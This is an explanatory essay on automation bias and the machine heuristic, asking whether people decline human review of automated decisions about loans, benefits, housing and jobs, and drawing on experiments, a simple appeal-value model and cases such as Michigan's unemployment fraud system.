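# Automation bias and the perceived impartiality of machines: why people decline human review

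## Human review as a fallback, and the claim that people decline it

Organisations increasingly use software to decide who gets a loan, a flat, a job interview or a benefit payment. Many also let applicants ask for a person to decide instead, or to review the software's decision. These arrangements are known generally as human fallback. The usual complaint is that people have no such option. A less familiar worry is that people who do have it don't use it, to their own detriment, because they believe machines are fair and don't make mistakes.

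Suppose a woman applies online to rent a flat, and a screening program rejects her within seconds. The program has attached another tenant's eviction to her file, a mistake that a clerk with both files open would spot in a minute. There is a button for human review under the rejection, but she doesn't press it. She may have thought that a computer treats everybody alike and has no reason to dislike her, or that computers don't confuse one tenant with another. But she may also have missed the button, expected a three-week wait when she needed somewhere to live by Friday, or assumed that the clerk would just read the screen back to her. In every case, the landlord's records would show a rejection and no request for review, so a researcher can't attribute the missing request to misplaced trust without ruling out the other explanations.

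### Ways of reaching a human

In an opt-out, the applicant asks for a human from the start, for example by claiming a benefit on paper instead of through the website. In a handover, the person switches to a human partway through, as when a caller dials zero to leave a phone menu. In an appeal, the person asks a human to review a decision the system has already made.

The role of trust probably depends on when people choose between the machine and a human. Someone deciding whether to opt out has little to go on except her general beliefs about machines, because the system hasn't yet done anything to her. A caller stuck in a phone menu has just seen how well it works. An applicant who has just been refused has a motive to doubt the system, whatever she thought of machines before.

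The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) after a year of public consultation. The blueprint sets out five principles for what people should be able to expect from automated systems that could meaningfully affect their rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The fifth is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The blueprint is not binding and, according to a disclaimer at the front, is not US government policy.

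Under that principle, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate", which depends on what someone could reasonably expect in the setting and how much harm the system could do. They should also get timely help from a human when a system fails, makes an error, or affects them in a way they want to contest. Reaching that human should not impose an unreasonable burden.

In its longer notes on the principle, the White House said organisations should give people a brief, clear notice that they may opt out, with instructions that are easy to find. They should test the opt-out process with people who have trouble using the automated system, since they are the most likely to need it. If a reviewer overrules the software, the organisation should update the decision throughout the system and undo the effects of the old one. For high-risk matters such as sentencing or medical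 care, a human should consider the case before the system can intervene, so that review doesn't depend on the person asking for it. Organisations should also publish how many people asked for a human, who chose one over the machine and how long they waited. These figures would help test whether people leave the option unused.

Most of the examples in the notes, though, are of people who wanted a human and couldn't get one. Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone, and no human alternative was readily available. A fraud detection program wrongly flagged unemployment claims, and people lost wages and tax refunds without a chance to explain themselves. One hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the cause, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.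 The notes mention automation bias as a problem for the staff who run and interpret these systems, but not the possibility that trust might also stop members of the public from asking for help.

It is still unclear whether people know that they can request human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequately informing them, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Unlike the Blueprint, European law binds companies on this point and requires meaningful human review of decisions that significantly affect people's lives. Uber said it would appeal, and that its policies include human review and ways to dispute a suspension. If some drivers never learned that they could dispute a suspension, their not doing so isn't evidence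 that they trusted the automated decision.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

The best-known early experiments on whether people defer too readily to machines come from aviation. They studied operators, meaning workers who use a system's output to do a job or to decide about someone else. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, fly scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead them into error. They used the term "automation bias" for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking for themselves.

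These errors come in two kinds. A commission error happens when someone acts on a wrong output without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning came on, even though the gauges read normal. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, if no warning sounds, a pilot might not look at a gauge that is in the red.

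*Automation*, a report to NASA by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges strayed into a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong directions, but that all the other instruments were always right.

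The eight trials contained 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students working without an aid. For another six events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student rejected every wrong recommendation, while 23 per cent followed all six.

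The students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they put its reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was 94 per cent, yet they followed it even with accurate gauges on the same screen. So automation bias doesn't require a belief that machines never err. Skitka's working assumption was that people hand over part of the job to the aid and stop watching as closely, which is more about attention and effort than about faith. Relying on the aid wasn't a bad policy overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

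When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance in an experiment, it had no significant effect. But pilots who reported that they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, so it can't show whether feeling accountable caused the checking or whether careful pilots are more likely to do both. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that they would have expected but that were never there, which is a reason to be cautious about people's accounts of why they trusted a machine.

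### From operators to the people affected

The rejected tenant is an affected person, the one the system decides about, and she lacks most of what helped Skitka's students. They had instructions, two practice runs with feedback and a hundred events in which to get a feel for the aid, while she has no training and faces a single decision. She may never find out whether it was right, because after a rejection no one sees how she would have done as a tenant there. The students could also check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but she can't see the file and has to ask somebody else to check it, which can take time and perhaps embarrass her.

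Other differences should make an affected person readier to challenge a wrong answer than a student in an experiment. A rental applicant wrongly reported as evicted stands to lose a flat, while a student who misses a gauge event loses little. The applicant also knows that she has never been evicted, which is a kind of evidence no operator has. Automation bias could therefore be stronger or weaker in affected people than in operators, and experiments on pilots can't settle which.

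In much of the discussion of automation bias, the affected person is harmed by somebody else's error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts "innocent bystanders" among those harmed, in cases that range from false legal accusations to deaths. A tenant who asks for human review still faces that danger, because the reviewer is also an operator who sees the program's verdict on the screen and may repeat the error the tenant wants corrected.

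### The machine heuristic

If pilots can fall into automation bias without having a high opinion of the machine, the claim that affected people decline human review must also rest on a belief about what machines are like. The usual candidate is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a machine is objective and accurate because it is a machine, instead of judging each case on its merits.

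The idea comes from S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State who was studying why people find some online information credible. He argued in 2008 that features of a screen can trigger such rules without the user reasoning about them. An interface that looks mechanical suggests to people that no one's opinions are involved, and a humanlike face or voice may weaken that impression. Part of his evidence was an experiment in which people read identical news stories but were told different things about who had selected them. They rated the stories higher when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. They gave the highest ratings when they thought other readers had selected the stories, so they weren't simply ranking machines above humans.

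In a later experiment, reported in *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) measured behaviour rather than ratings. They had 160 people make airline reservations with either a machine or a human agent, and found that people were more willing to give the machine their credit card details. People who believed strongly in the heuristic disclosed more to the machine than those who believed in it weakly, but the two groups behaved alike with the human agent. In Penn State's account of the study, Sundar said that the choice of agent made no difference to people who didn't believe in the heuristic. He also pointed out that the people who run a machine may intend to exploit users' data even if the machine has no such intention.

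The airline study is evidence that a belief about machines can change what some people do. But the belief was that machines are safer with private information, and a traveller can trust a machine with her card number without thinking it would judge her rental application well. Participants also couldn't refuse a machine's decision, because the machine didn't decide anything.

The shortcut also combines perceived impartiality, the belief that a machine treats everyone alike and takes no side, with perceived infallibility, the belief that it makes no mistakes, or almost none. A machine can be impartial and still make mistakes. For example, a program that mixes up files at random is impartial in a way, but it will still reject the wrong tenant. Someone who trusts it because it has no personal grudges has a reason not to suspect prejudice, but no reason to rule out a mix-up.

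### The claim itself

In July 2024, four computer scientists at Harvard and Brown applied this kind of thinking to human fallback in a working paper, *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024). They went through the Blueprint's principles and gathered research that might help people put them into practice. Human alternatives seemed relatively easy to provide. The researchers wrote that anyone deploying an automated system can add an option to choose a human.

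Oesterling and colleagues warned that people may not ask for a human "even when it could be in their best interests", because they perceive automated systems as impartial and unable to make mistakes. A system's speed and interface also affect how far people trust it, they added, and explanations can raise trust even when they are wrong or misleading. They concluded that a person who gets an explanation becomes more likely to accept the automated decision and less likely to request a human. Their example of someone who might want a human is a patient whose clinic screens for heart disease with a model known to be biased against a group she belongs to.

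The paper cites experimental work on explanations, and a review of research on trust in AI for speed and interface. It cites nothing for the sentence about impartiality and the inability to err, which makes the main psychological claim. That sentence is hedged with "may", and it's a reasonable conjecture given the work on pilots and on the machine heuristic. But it holds only if people believe the system in front of them is impartial and can't err, those beliefs are what stops them from asking for human review, and a human would have been likely to give them a better result. Evidence that something raises trust covers only part of this, since a person can trust a system a little more and still ask for human review.

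Oesterling and colleagues noted that plenty of research looks at humans and machines working on a decision together, but that the setting in which a person chooses between them "is less studied". They said it was unclear how offering a human alternative changes the way people use automated systems.

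## When a person would benefit from human review

People who decline human review lose out only if the review would have helped them. That depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong, how good reviewers are at correcting wrong decisions, how much is at stake, and how much trouble it is to request a review. The model below uses made-up figures to illustrate how these factors combine.

### A simple model of an appeal

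Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, and r the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is wrong. G is what the person gains from a correction, and c is what it costs to ask, counting time and bother as well as money. On average an appeal is worth p × r × G, so it pays to appeal when

p × r × G > c

Suppose a benefits agency's software cuts a man's unemployment payments by $1,200, and an appeal would take an afternoon that he values at $60. Three in eight of these cuts are wrong (p = 0.375), and reviewers correct four in five of the wrong ones (r = 0.8). An appeal would therefore recover an average of 0.375 × 0.8 × $1,200 = $360, six times the value of his afternoon. If a thousand claimants in his position appealed, roughly 375 would have had their payments cut wrongly, and 300 of those would get their money back.

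But perhaps he believes that the software gets only one cut in twenty wrong. He then values the appeal at 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,200 = $48, which is less than $60, so he lets the cut stand. His reasoning is sound, but his value for p is wrong, and that error costs him $300 on average. People who trusted machines too much would suffer this kind of loss.

If the reviewer merely confirms whatever is on the screen, r might be 0.1. An appeal would then be worth $45, and he would be right not to file one, even with three in eight cuts wrong.

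He can make the $300 mistake without thinking the software infallible. With these figures and a good reviewer, anyone who puts p below one in sixteen will decline review. If the cut were $12,000, though, the threshold would drop to one in 160, and a man who expected one error in twenty would appeal. So slightly overestimating the machine's accuracy is enough to stop appeals over small sums. When a home or a year's income is at stake, people would have to think the machine nearly infallible, or have some other reason for not asking for review.

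p also depends on what the person knows. Three in eight is right for a claimant who knows only that the software cut his payments. The tenant with someone else's eviction on her file should put p close to 1 once she learns why the software rejected her. If her other figures were the same as the claimant's, an appeal would be worth $120 to her even with the reviewer who corrects one error in ten. Trust in machines is more likely to harm people when they can't check the facts behind a decision, as with a credit score or a risk rating.

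A true statement about a system's accuracy can also mislead people about p. Suppose software screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest claims, or 99. The software is right about nearly 99 per cent of all claims, yet more than half of the 189 claims it flags are honest. A claimant who has read that the system is 99 per cent accurate might think there is a one in a hundred chance that his fraud flag is a mistake, when the chance is about one in two.

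The usual reasons people don't ask for review affect different parts of the calculation. Believing that machines are impartial or infallible lowers a person's believed p. Speed makes asking seem more burdensome by comparison, because a three-week wait for a reviewer feels longer after a decision that took three seconds. An explanation of the decision can lower the believed p if it sounds sensible, or raise it if the person knows it to be false. Doubts about the reviewer lower r, and someone who has never heard of the option doesn't make the calculation. Of these, only a believed p that is too low counts as misplaced trust in the machine.

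### Unappealed fraud findings in Michigan

The true p can be much higher than three in eight. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan relied mostly on a computer system to flag unemployment fraud. WKAR (2017), a local broadcaster, reported that thousands of people faced penalties, docked wages and lost tax refunds before the state admitted that the system was wrong.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made on its own and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. It was refunding more than $20.8 million, an average of about $330 across all the reviewed cases, including those it did not reverse. An appeal would probably have been worth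 an afternoon's work for most of these people.

However, a reversal rate combines p with r, and the reviewers in 2017 worked under new management after a public scandal, so someone who appealed in 2014 might have met a less sympathetic official. The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. They presumably stood to gain relief from the penalty, not the benefit itself. These figures also don't explain why people hadn't appealed.

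The 44 per cent is discouraging for anyone who hopes a human will catch the machine's mistakes. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on appeals against automated decisions, calls it not much better than flipping a coin. But the agency didn't send cases to investigators at random, so we can't tell from the gap between 85 and 44 per cent how many errors the investigators caught.

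### How well reviewers correct errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggests that they can't. People ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Green expected little from review after the fact, since people have to request it once the harm is done and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

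A forecasting experiment supports some of this. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants worked from nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose a forecast from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the forecast unchanged, while others could adjust it.

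Participants who couldn't adjust the forecast chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and the option to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. But adjustment also made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants changed 63 per cent of the forecasts, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they were slightly less likely to change the forecasts with the largest errors (60 per cent) than the rest (64 per cent). When they did change a badly wrong forecast, they moved it by less.

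It's unclear how far this applies to appeals. A forecast goes badly wrong when a teenager's profile is misleading, and the participants were second-guessing the model using only that profile, the same information the model had. In an appeal, the affected person can produce new evidence, such as a payslip or a letter from a landlord.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, but they have other information too. A glitch made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones the software should have shown them.

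The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high, which are closer to what an affected person would complain about. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate cases flagged as highest-risk. They investigated 66 per cent of all these cases and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Some of the investigations of wrongly flagged families may have been warranted for other reasons. But the difference is small, so a wrongly flagged family couldn't count on the worker noticing the mistake.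 Below the top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to the call and to the county's records, where the correct information was still available. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived. The study looked back at past decisions and couldn't test either explanation, but both would account for the contrast with the forecasting experiment. A reviewer who opens the original file may find a mistake that no one could find from the score alone.

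Another study comes closer to measuring r directly. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of faces to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm had mistaken for each other, and three pairs of the same person. The volunteers rejected around nine in ten of the false matches made at a lenient security setting, and around eight in ten of those made at a strict one, so the model's figure of 0.8 is plausible. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI (2026)*, a simulation of error checks in the American food benefit programme, also uses 0.8 as the share of real errors that reviewers correct, but this is an assumption rather than a measurement.

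But the volunteers also readily said that two faces were different. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches, perhaps because most of the pairs they saw were of different people and because Edakoth and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as "different". A traveller whom a machine has confused with a criminal would benefit from such a reviewer. The border agency might object, since the same reviewer would reject a third of the correct matches.

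At a stricter security setting, an algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the people it does confuse look more alike, and the volunteers missed more than twice as many of these false matches. In the model, this means p and r can fall together. As a system improves, an appeal may become less valuable, both because there are fewer mistakes to correct and because a person is less likely to notice those that remain.

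The volunteers also didn't know what the algorithm had decided, whereas a reviewer in an appeal usually does, and this difference probably matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. When the system was wrong, participants judged more accurately before they saw its answer than after. A reviewer might therefore correct more errors by reading the file before looking at the machine's verdict.

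Better tools might help too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* reports a test with people who checked whether creditors' paperwork met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Accuracy was roughly 88 per cent without an AI assistant and 5.3 percentage points higher with one, and people with the assistant worked faster on most of the requirements. But they were checking documents against a list, so the result is little evidence of how well a reviewer would judge a prediction, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent.

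### What an appeal adds

Most of this research concerns people who routinely check a machine's output without hearing from the person affected. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue that humans should review a decision only when someone appeals it. Checking everything is expensive and can make decisions worse. An appeal brings in the person affected, who is most likely to know what the machine missed.

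Psychologists call such a missing fact a "broken-leg cue", after an example of Paul Meehl's. An algorithm may be right to predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, unless he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be worth including in the algorithm, but a professor with a broken leg would certainly mention it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a patient in Hawaii, who might wait unusually long for a kidney because of the distance from the mainland. A reviewer who learns where the patient lives could reasonably depart from the algorithm's ranking.

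If that's right, r should be higher in appeals than the forecasting experiment suggests, at least for people with something new to tell the reviewer. Cohen and colleagues admit there is little direct evidence comparing the arrangements. The value of r will also depend on the reviewer's instructions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that on questions where machines are more accurate, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs a second look, a reviewer might step in only for a clear error. That would protect good decisions but leave more of the wrong ones in place.

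Their example from fertility treatment shows how much G can vary between people who face the same system. An algorithm can rank embryos and help decide which one, if any, to implant. A young couple who can afford another round of treatment may be content to let it decide. An older woman may have no eggs left to retrieve, so a wrong rejection could mean she never has a child. For her, even a small chance of error would be reason enough to ask for a specialist.

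People can also gain from an appeal when the machine was right. The essay in Psyche gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who appeal against low exam grades that their children deserved, and who win because the human reviewers are fallible. Their success increases the total number of errors. The model counts only the correction of wrong decisions, so it understates the value of an appeal to someone facing a lenient reviewer.

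### Choosing a human beforehand

Someone who opts out is choosing between two decision-makers, so what matters is how often each of them would wrongly refuse her. If m is that chance for the machine and h is the chance for the human, opting out pays when

(m − h) × G > c

If $1,200 is at stake and choosing a human costs $60, the choice is worthwhile only if the human's error rate is more than five percentage points lower than the machine's. If the software wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible people and clerks wrongly refuse 15 per cent, an eligible woman who chooses a clerk spends $60 and loses another $60 on average through the clerks' extra mistakes. She might do better to let the software decide and appeal if it refuses her, because a clerk who is less accurate overall can still catch some of the machine's errors on a second look.

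Machines do often have a lower error rate than people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On decision tasks, the AI alone did better than people alone. People with AI did better than people without it, by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review of mostly older systems, found a similar shortfall. In that review, combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

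These are averages over very different tasks, and few of the experiments in the newer review tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of their agents' work. Still, the averages make it hard to say that people who stick with the machine generally act against their own interests. Someone who knows of nothing unusual about her case may well be better off with the software.

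One exception comes from a courtroom. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal justice and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

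Averages can also hide differences between groups. If the software in the earlier example wrongly refuses 25 per cent of eligible people from the woman's own background, and clerks still refuse 15 per cent, opting out is worth $120 to her and costs $60. The patient whose clinic uses a heart disease model biased against her group is in the same position. To choose well, either woman would need the error rates for people like her, which clinics and agencies seldom give to the people they assess.

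Human review may leave a person worse off even when the reviewer is accurate. LendingClub, an American lending platform, used an algorithm to price loans and randomly selected some borrowers for human review. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) found that reviewed borrowers paid higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict who would default, so the reviewers apparently caught real risks that the algorithm had missed, though Woo and colleagues think they may also have been overcautious. A borrower who asked for human review in the hope of a fairer price might therefore have got a price that was fairer but higher.

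People don't seem to take into account the risk that a human reviewer will turn an approval into a refusal. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues asked 295 people to imagine applying for a loan. They could choose a bank where a human checked the decision before it went out, or one where they could appeal to a human afterwards. They tended to prefer the earlier check, although an appeal avoids this risk because applicants who have been approved have no reason to appeal. In a second study, with 974 people, telling some participants that a human's revision could also go against them made the appeal more attractive. The loans were imaginary, but the participants may have expected too much of the human reviewer.

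## The belief that machines are impartial

When people call a machine impartial, they may mean that it ignores who they are, or that its decisions don't put any group at a disadvantage. A machine can be impartial in the first sense but not the second. To check the first, we could change only the ethnicity in an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. To check the second, we'd have to compare results across groups, such as how often the machine refuses people who qualify.

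### A rule based on postcodes

Suppose a lender's software refuses every applicant from the northern postcode of a town and accepts everyone from the southern one. It has no record of anyone's ethnicity. Of 1,000 applicants from an ethnic minority, 700 live in the north, compared with 200 of 1,000 applicants from the majority. The software therefore refuses 70 per cent of the minority applicants and 20 per cent of the majority applicants, although it treats everyone in the same postcode alike. If nine in ten of those refused in each group would have repaid their loans, it wrongly refuses 630 people from the minority and 180 from the majority.

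In this example, p, the chance that a refusal is wrong, is 0.9 for everyone the software refuses. A woman from the north therefore has good reason to ask a human to look at her payslips. She might reason, correctly, that the software can't be prejudiced against her because it has no data on her ethnicity, but this has no bearing on whether she would have repaid the loan. She also can't notice the unequal refusal rates, because she only knows about her own refusal.

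Software can also learn to favour one group, without disliking any other, from the decisions of the people it is meant to help or replace. In 2015 Amazon tested a program for sorting job applications and found that it favoured men. In Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, Carey Morewedge, a marketing professor there, attributes any bias in the program to the managers whose hiring decisions it would have learned from.

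Believing that machines are impartial could keep people from using a human fallback in two ways. Before a decision, someone who suspects that a human would be prejudiced against her might choose the machine. After a decision, she might not see an unequal result as biased, and so see no reason to contest it.

### Choosing a machine to avoid a prejudiced human

Some people do choose machines because they believe them to be impartial. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 2,090 Americans read about computer programs that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. About 24 per cent said they would apply for a job with an employer that hired this way. Their most common reason, given by 43 per cent of them, was that the program would be fairer and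 less biased. Those who gave this reason were only about a tenth of all respondents. Three-quarters of respondents wouldn't apply, and fewer than 2 per cent of those mentioned fairness or bias as a concern.

A series of online experiments found a similar split between what people think of machines and what they choose. In the first, 119 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide using personal judgement, and at the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. They rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the program), and the average was 4.2. The effect size, d, was 0.81 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

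Yet 77 per cent of these people wanted the manager to decide. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant objected that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account. Applicants who expect to make a good impression have reason to prefer a manager they can impress over an impartial machine.

In the second experiment, 369 people chose between a human and an AI program for decisions about a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan. This time the researchers described the human as partial to certain kinds of people, and the program as indifferent to characteristics such as race, gender and age. Participants chose the human 63 per cent of the time when the human's preferences favoured them, and 19 per cent of the time when the preferences went against them. When participants didn't know which way the preferences would go, 63 per cent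 chose the program.

Employers don't normally tell applicants that the person reading their CV is prejudiced, and the third experiment only hinted at prejudice. Its 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the profession either respected or looked down on, and then chose who would interview them for a new job. Of those who imagined being looked down on, 41 per cent chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Expecting to be judged unfairly doubled the share of people who chose AI, though most people in both groups still chose a human.

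Picking a decision-maker in advance resembles choosing whether to opt out. If real applicants behave like these participants, those who decline a human will disproportionately be people who expect a human to treat them badly, and some of them will be right. A woman who avoids a clerk she expects to be prejudiced is worse off only if she has misjudged the clerk or if the software is worse than she thinks, perhaps because it was trained on decisions by similar clerks. Evidence that people choose machines to escape prejudice therefore doesn't show that the choice harms them.

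### Choices with money at stake

Nobody in those experiments stood to lose a job or a loan. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) ran an experiment in which the choice affected how much people took home. They recruited 362 participants through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. A few acted as decision-makers, and the rest earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a logic puzzle. The researchers then paired the earners, and a decision-maker could redistribute the tokens within each pair.

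In the main part of the experiment, participants could choose whether a human or an algorithm would make the decision. If the two members of a pair disagreed, the choice was made at random. The human was told to be fair and received the same pay whatever the decision. The algorithm followed patterns in a survey that asked about 500 people how they would divide the tokens, and participants knew roughly how it worked.

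Chugunova and Luhan made favouritism possible with a standard method from social psychology. At the start, they asked everyone whether they preferred a painting by Paul Klee or one by Wassily Kandinsky, because even such a trivial difference can lead people to favour their own group. In some sessions, the human decision-maker could see which painting each member of the pair preferred, and the participants knew this.

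Whether the human could see the preferences made almost no difference to participants' choices. They chose the algorithm 63 per cent of the time when the human couldn't see them and 64 per cent when the human could. Even participants who shared the human's taste while their partner didn't, and so might have hoped for special treatment, chose the algorithm 63 per cent of the time.

Participants in sessions where the human could see the preferences rated the decisions about 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales for fairness and satisfaction. They seem to have noticed the possibility of bias and disliked it, which makes it less likely that they thought a shared taste in painting was too weak a bond to worry about. There was also weak evidence that people who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased were more likely to choose the human, so general opinions about human bias may have affected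 the choice a little, even though the prospect of bias from this particular human didn't.

Participants who could choose between a human and an algorithm mostly chose the algorithm, but they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for fairness and were more satisfied with them. The difference in satisfaction was only small when the analysis also included people without a choice. Both analyses controlled for how many tokens people had gained or lost.

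The algorithm's decisions could also be arbitrary, even though it ignored who people were. It made a separate random draw for each kind of token, with odds based on the survey. For example, if one person had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, it left the earnings unchanged about 76 per cent of the time and split them equally about 22 per cent of the time. Two pairs with identical earnings could therefore get different results. In 12 per cent of cases the algorithm's decisions didn't fit any single principle of fairness, compared with 5 per cent for the humans, and participants rated such decisions much lower.

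Participants in this experiment could not appeal. If they could have, some who chose the algorithm might have wanted a human to review the result.

Another laboratory experiment let people choose who would punish them. In each of 20 rounds, four members of a five-person group received 200 points each and were supposed to put all of them into a shared project. Anyone who held points back was penalized, and could choose whether a computer or the fifth member, acting as judge, set the penalty. In one version, a table fixed the penalty, so the choice couldn't affect it. In another, there were two possible penalties. Someone who had kept half of their points, for instance, would lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked one at random, while the human judge could choose. In a third version, participants didn't know how the computer or the judge would set the penalty.

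People who had broken the rule by a large amount preferred the computer when they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. This preference does not require a belief that computers are fair. In the example, the computer's penalty would average 122.5 points, and choosing the human would lower the expected penalty only if the human was more likely than not to be lenient. Someone who has cheated the group badly might reasonably doubt that. Participants rated penalties from humans and computers as about equally fair, except that a mild penalty seemed fairer if a human had chosen it. So some people may avoid human review because they expect an unbiased human to disapprove of what they did.

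### Failing to see a machine's result as biased

People's beliefs about machines may affect how they interpret a machine's decision after they receive it. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) compared people's reactions to gender and racial disparities in decisions made by algorithms and by humans. People were less likely to see the algorithms' decisions as biased, because they believed that algorithms apply rules regardless of who is being judged and so are more likely to treat everyone equally.

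The postcode example shows the flaw in this reasoning, because the lender's software applies its rule blindly and still refuses the minority at three and a half times the rate of the majority. Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that people became more inclined to accept stereotypes that could justify the disparity, and less willing to act against it. Members of stigmatised groups, too, were less likely to see bias in an algorithm's decisions. This is some of the best evidence that perceived impartiality stops people from challenging machines, although being willing to act against a disparity is not the same as filing an appeal.

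Bigman and colleagues studied the question by looking at moral outrage. In one of their studies, 216 people read about a husband and wife who owned everything jointly and applied for credit cards. The husband got a limit of $10,000 and the wife $500, and an internal audit suggested that the decision-maker systematically favoured men. Half the participants read that the decision-maker was an algorithm called CompNet, and the other half that it was an employee called Jonathan Miller.

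Participants explained in their own words why the man had got more. Two coders who didn't know the hypothesis rated these explanations from 1 (purely statistical reasons) to 5 (clear sexism). The average was 4.35 for Miller and 3.55 for CompNet, the algorithm (d = 0.74). Participants were more likely to give an innocent explanation for the algorithm, but on average their explanations still leaned towards sexism as the cause.

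In four further studies, participants read about hiring discrimination at Amazon by either a person or an algorithm and rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

| Type of discrimination | Participants analysed | Outrage at the algorithm | Outrage at the human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 113 | 5.55 | 6.42 | 0.80 |
| Age | 228 | 5.40 | 5.83 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 229 | 5.62 | 6.20 | 0.46 |
| Gender, broadly representative UK sample | 1,275 | 5.93 | 6.22 | 0.26 |

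These figures come from a draft with six sets of studies. In the peer-reviewed version, Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring.

The difference is consistent, but it was smallest in the largest and most representative sample, and the algorithm still caused a lot of outrage. Someone who rates her outrage at 5.9 out of 7 is unlikely to think there is nothing to contest. The difference could explain why people don't appeal only if a modest drop in outrage were enough to stop them from objecting.

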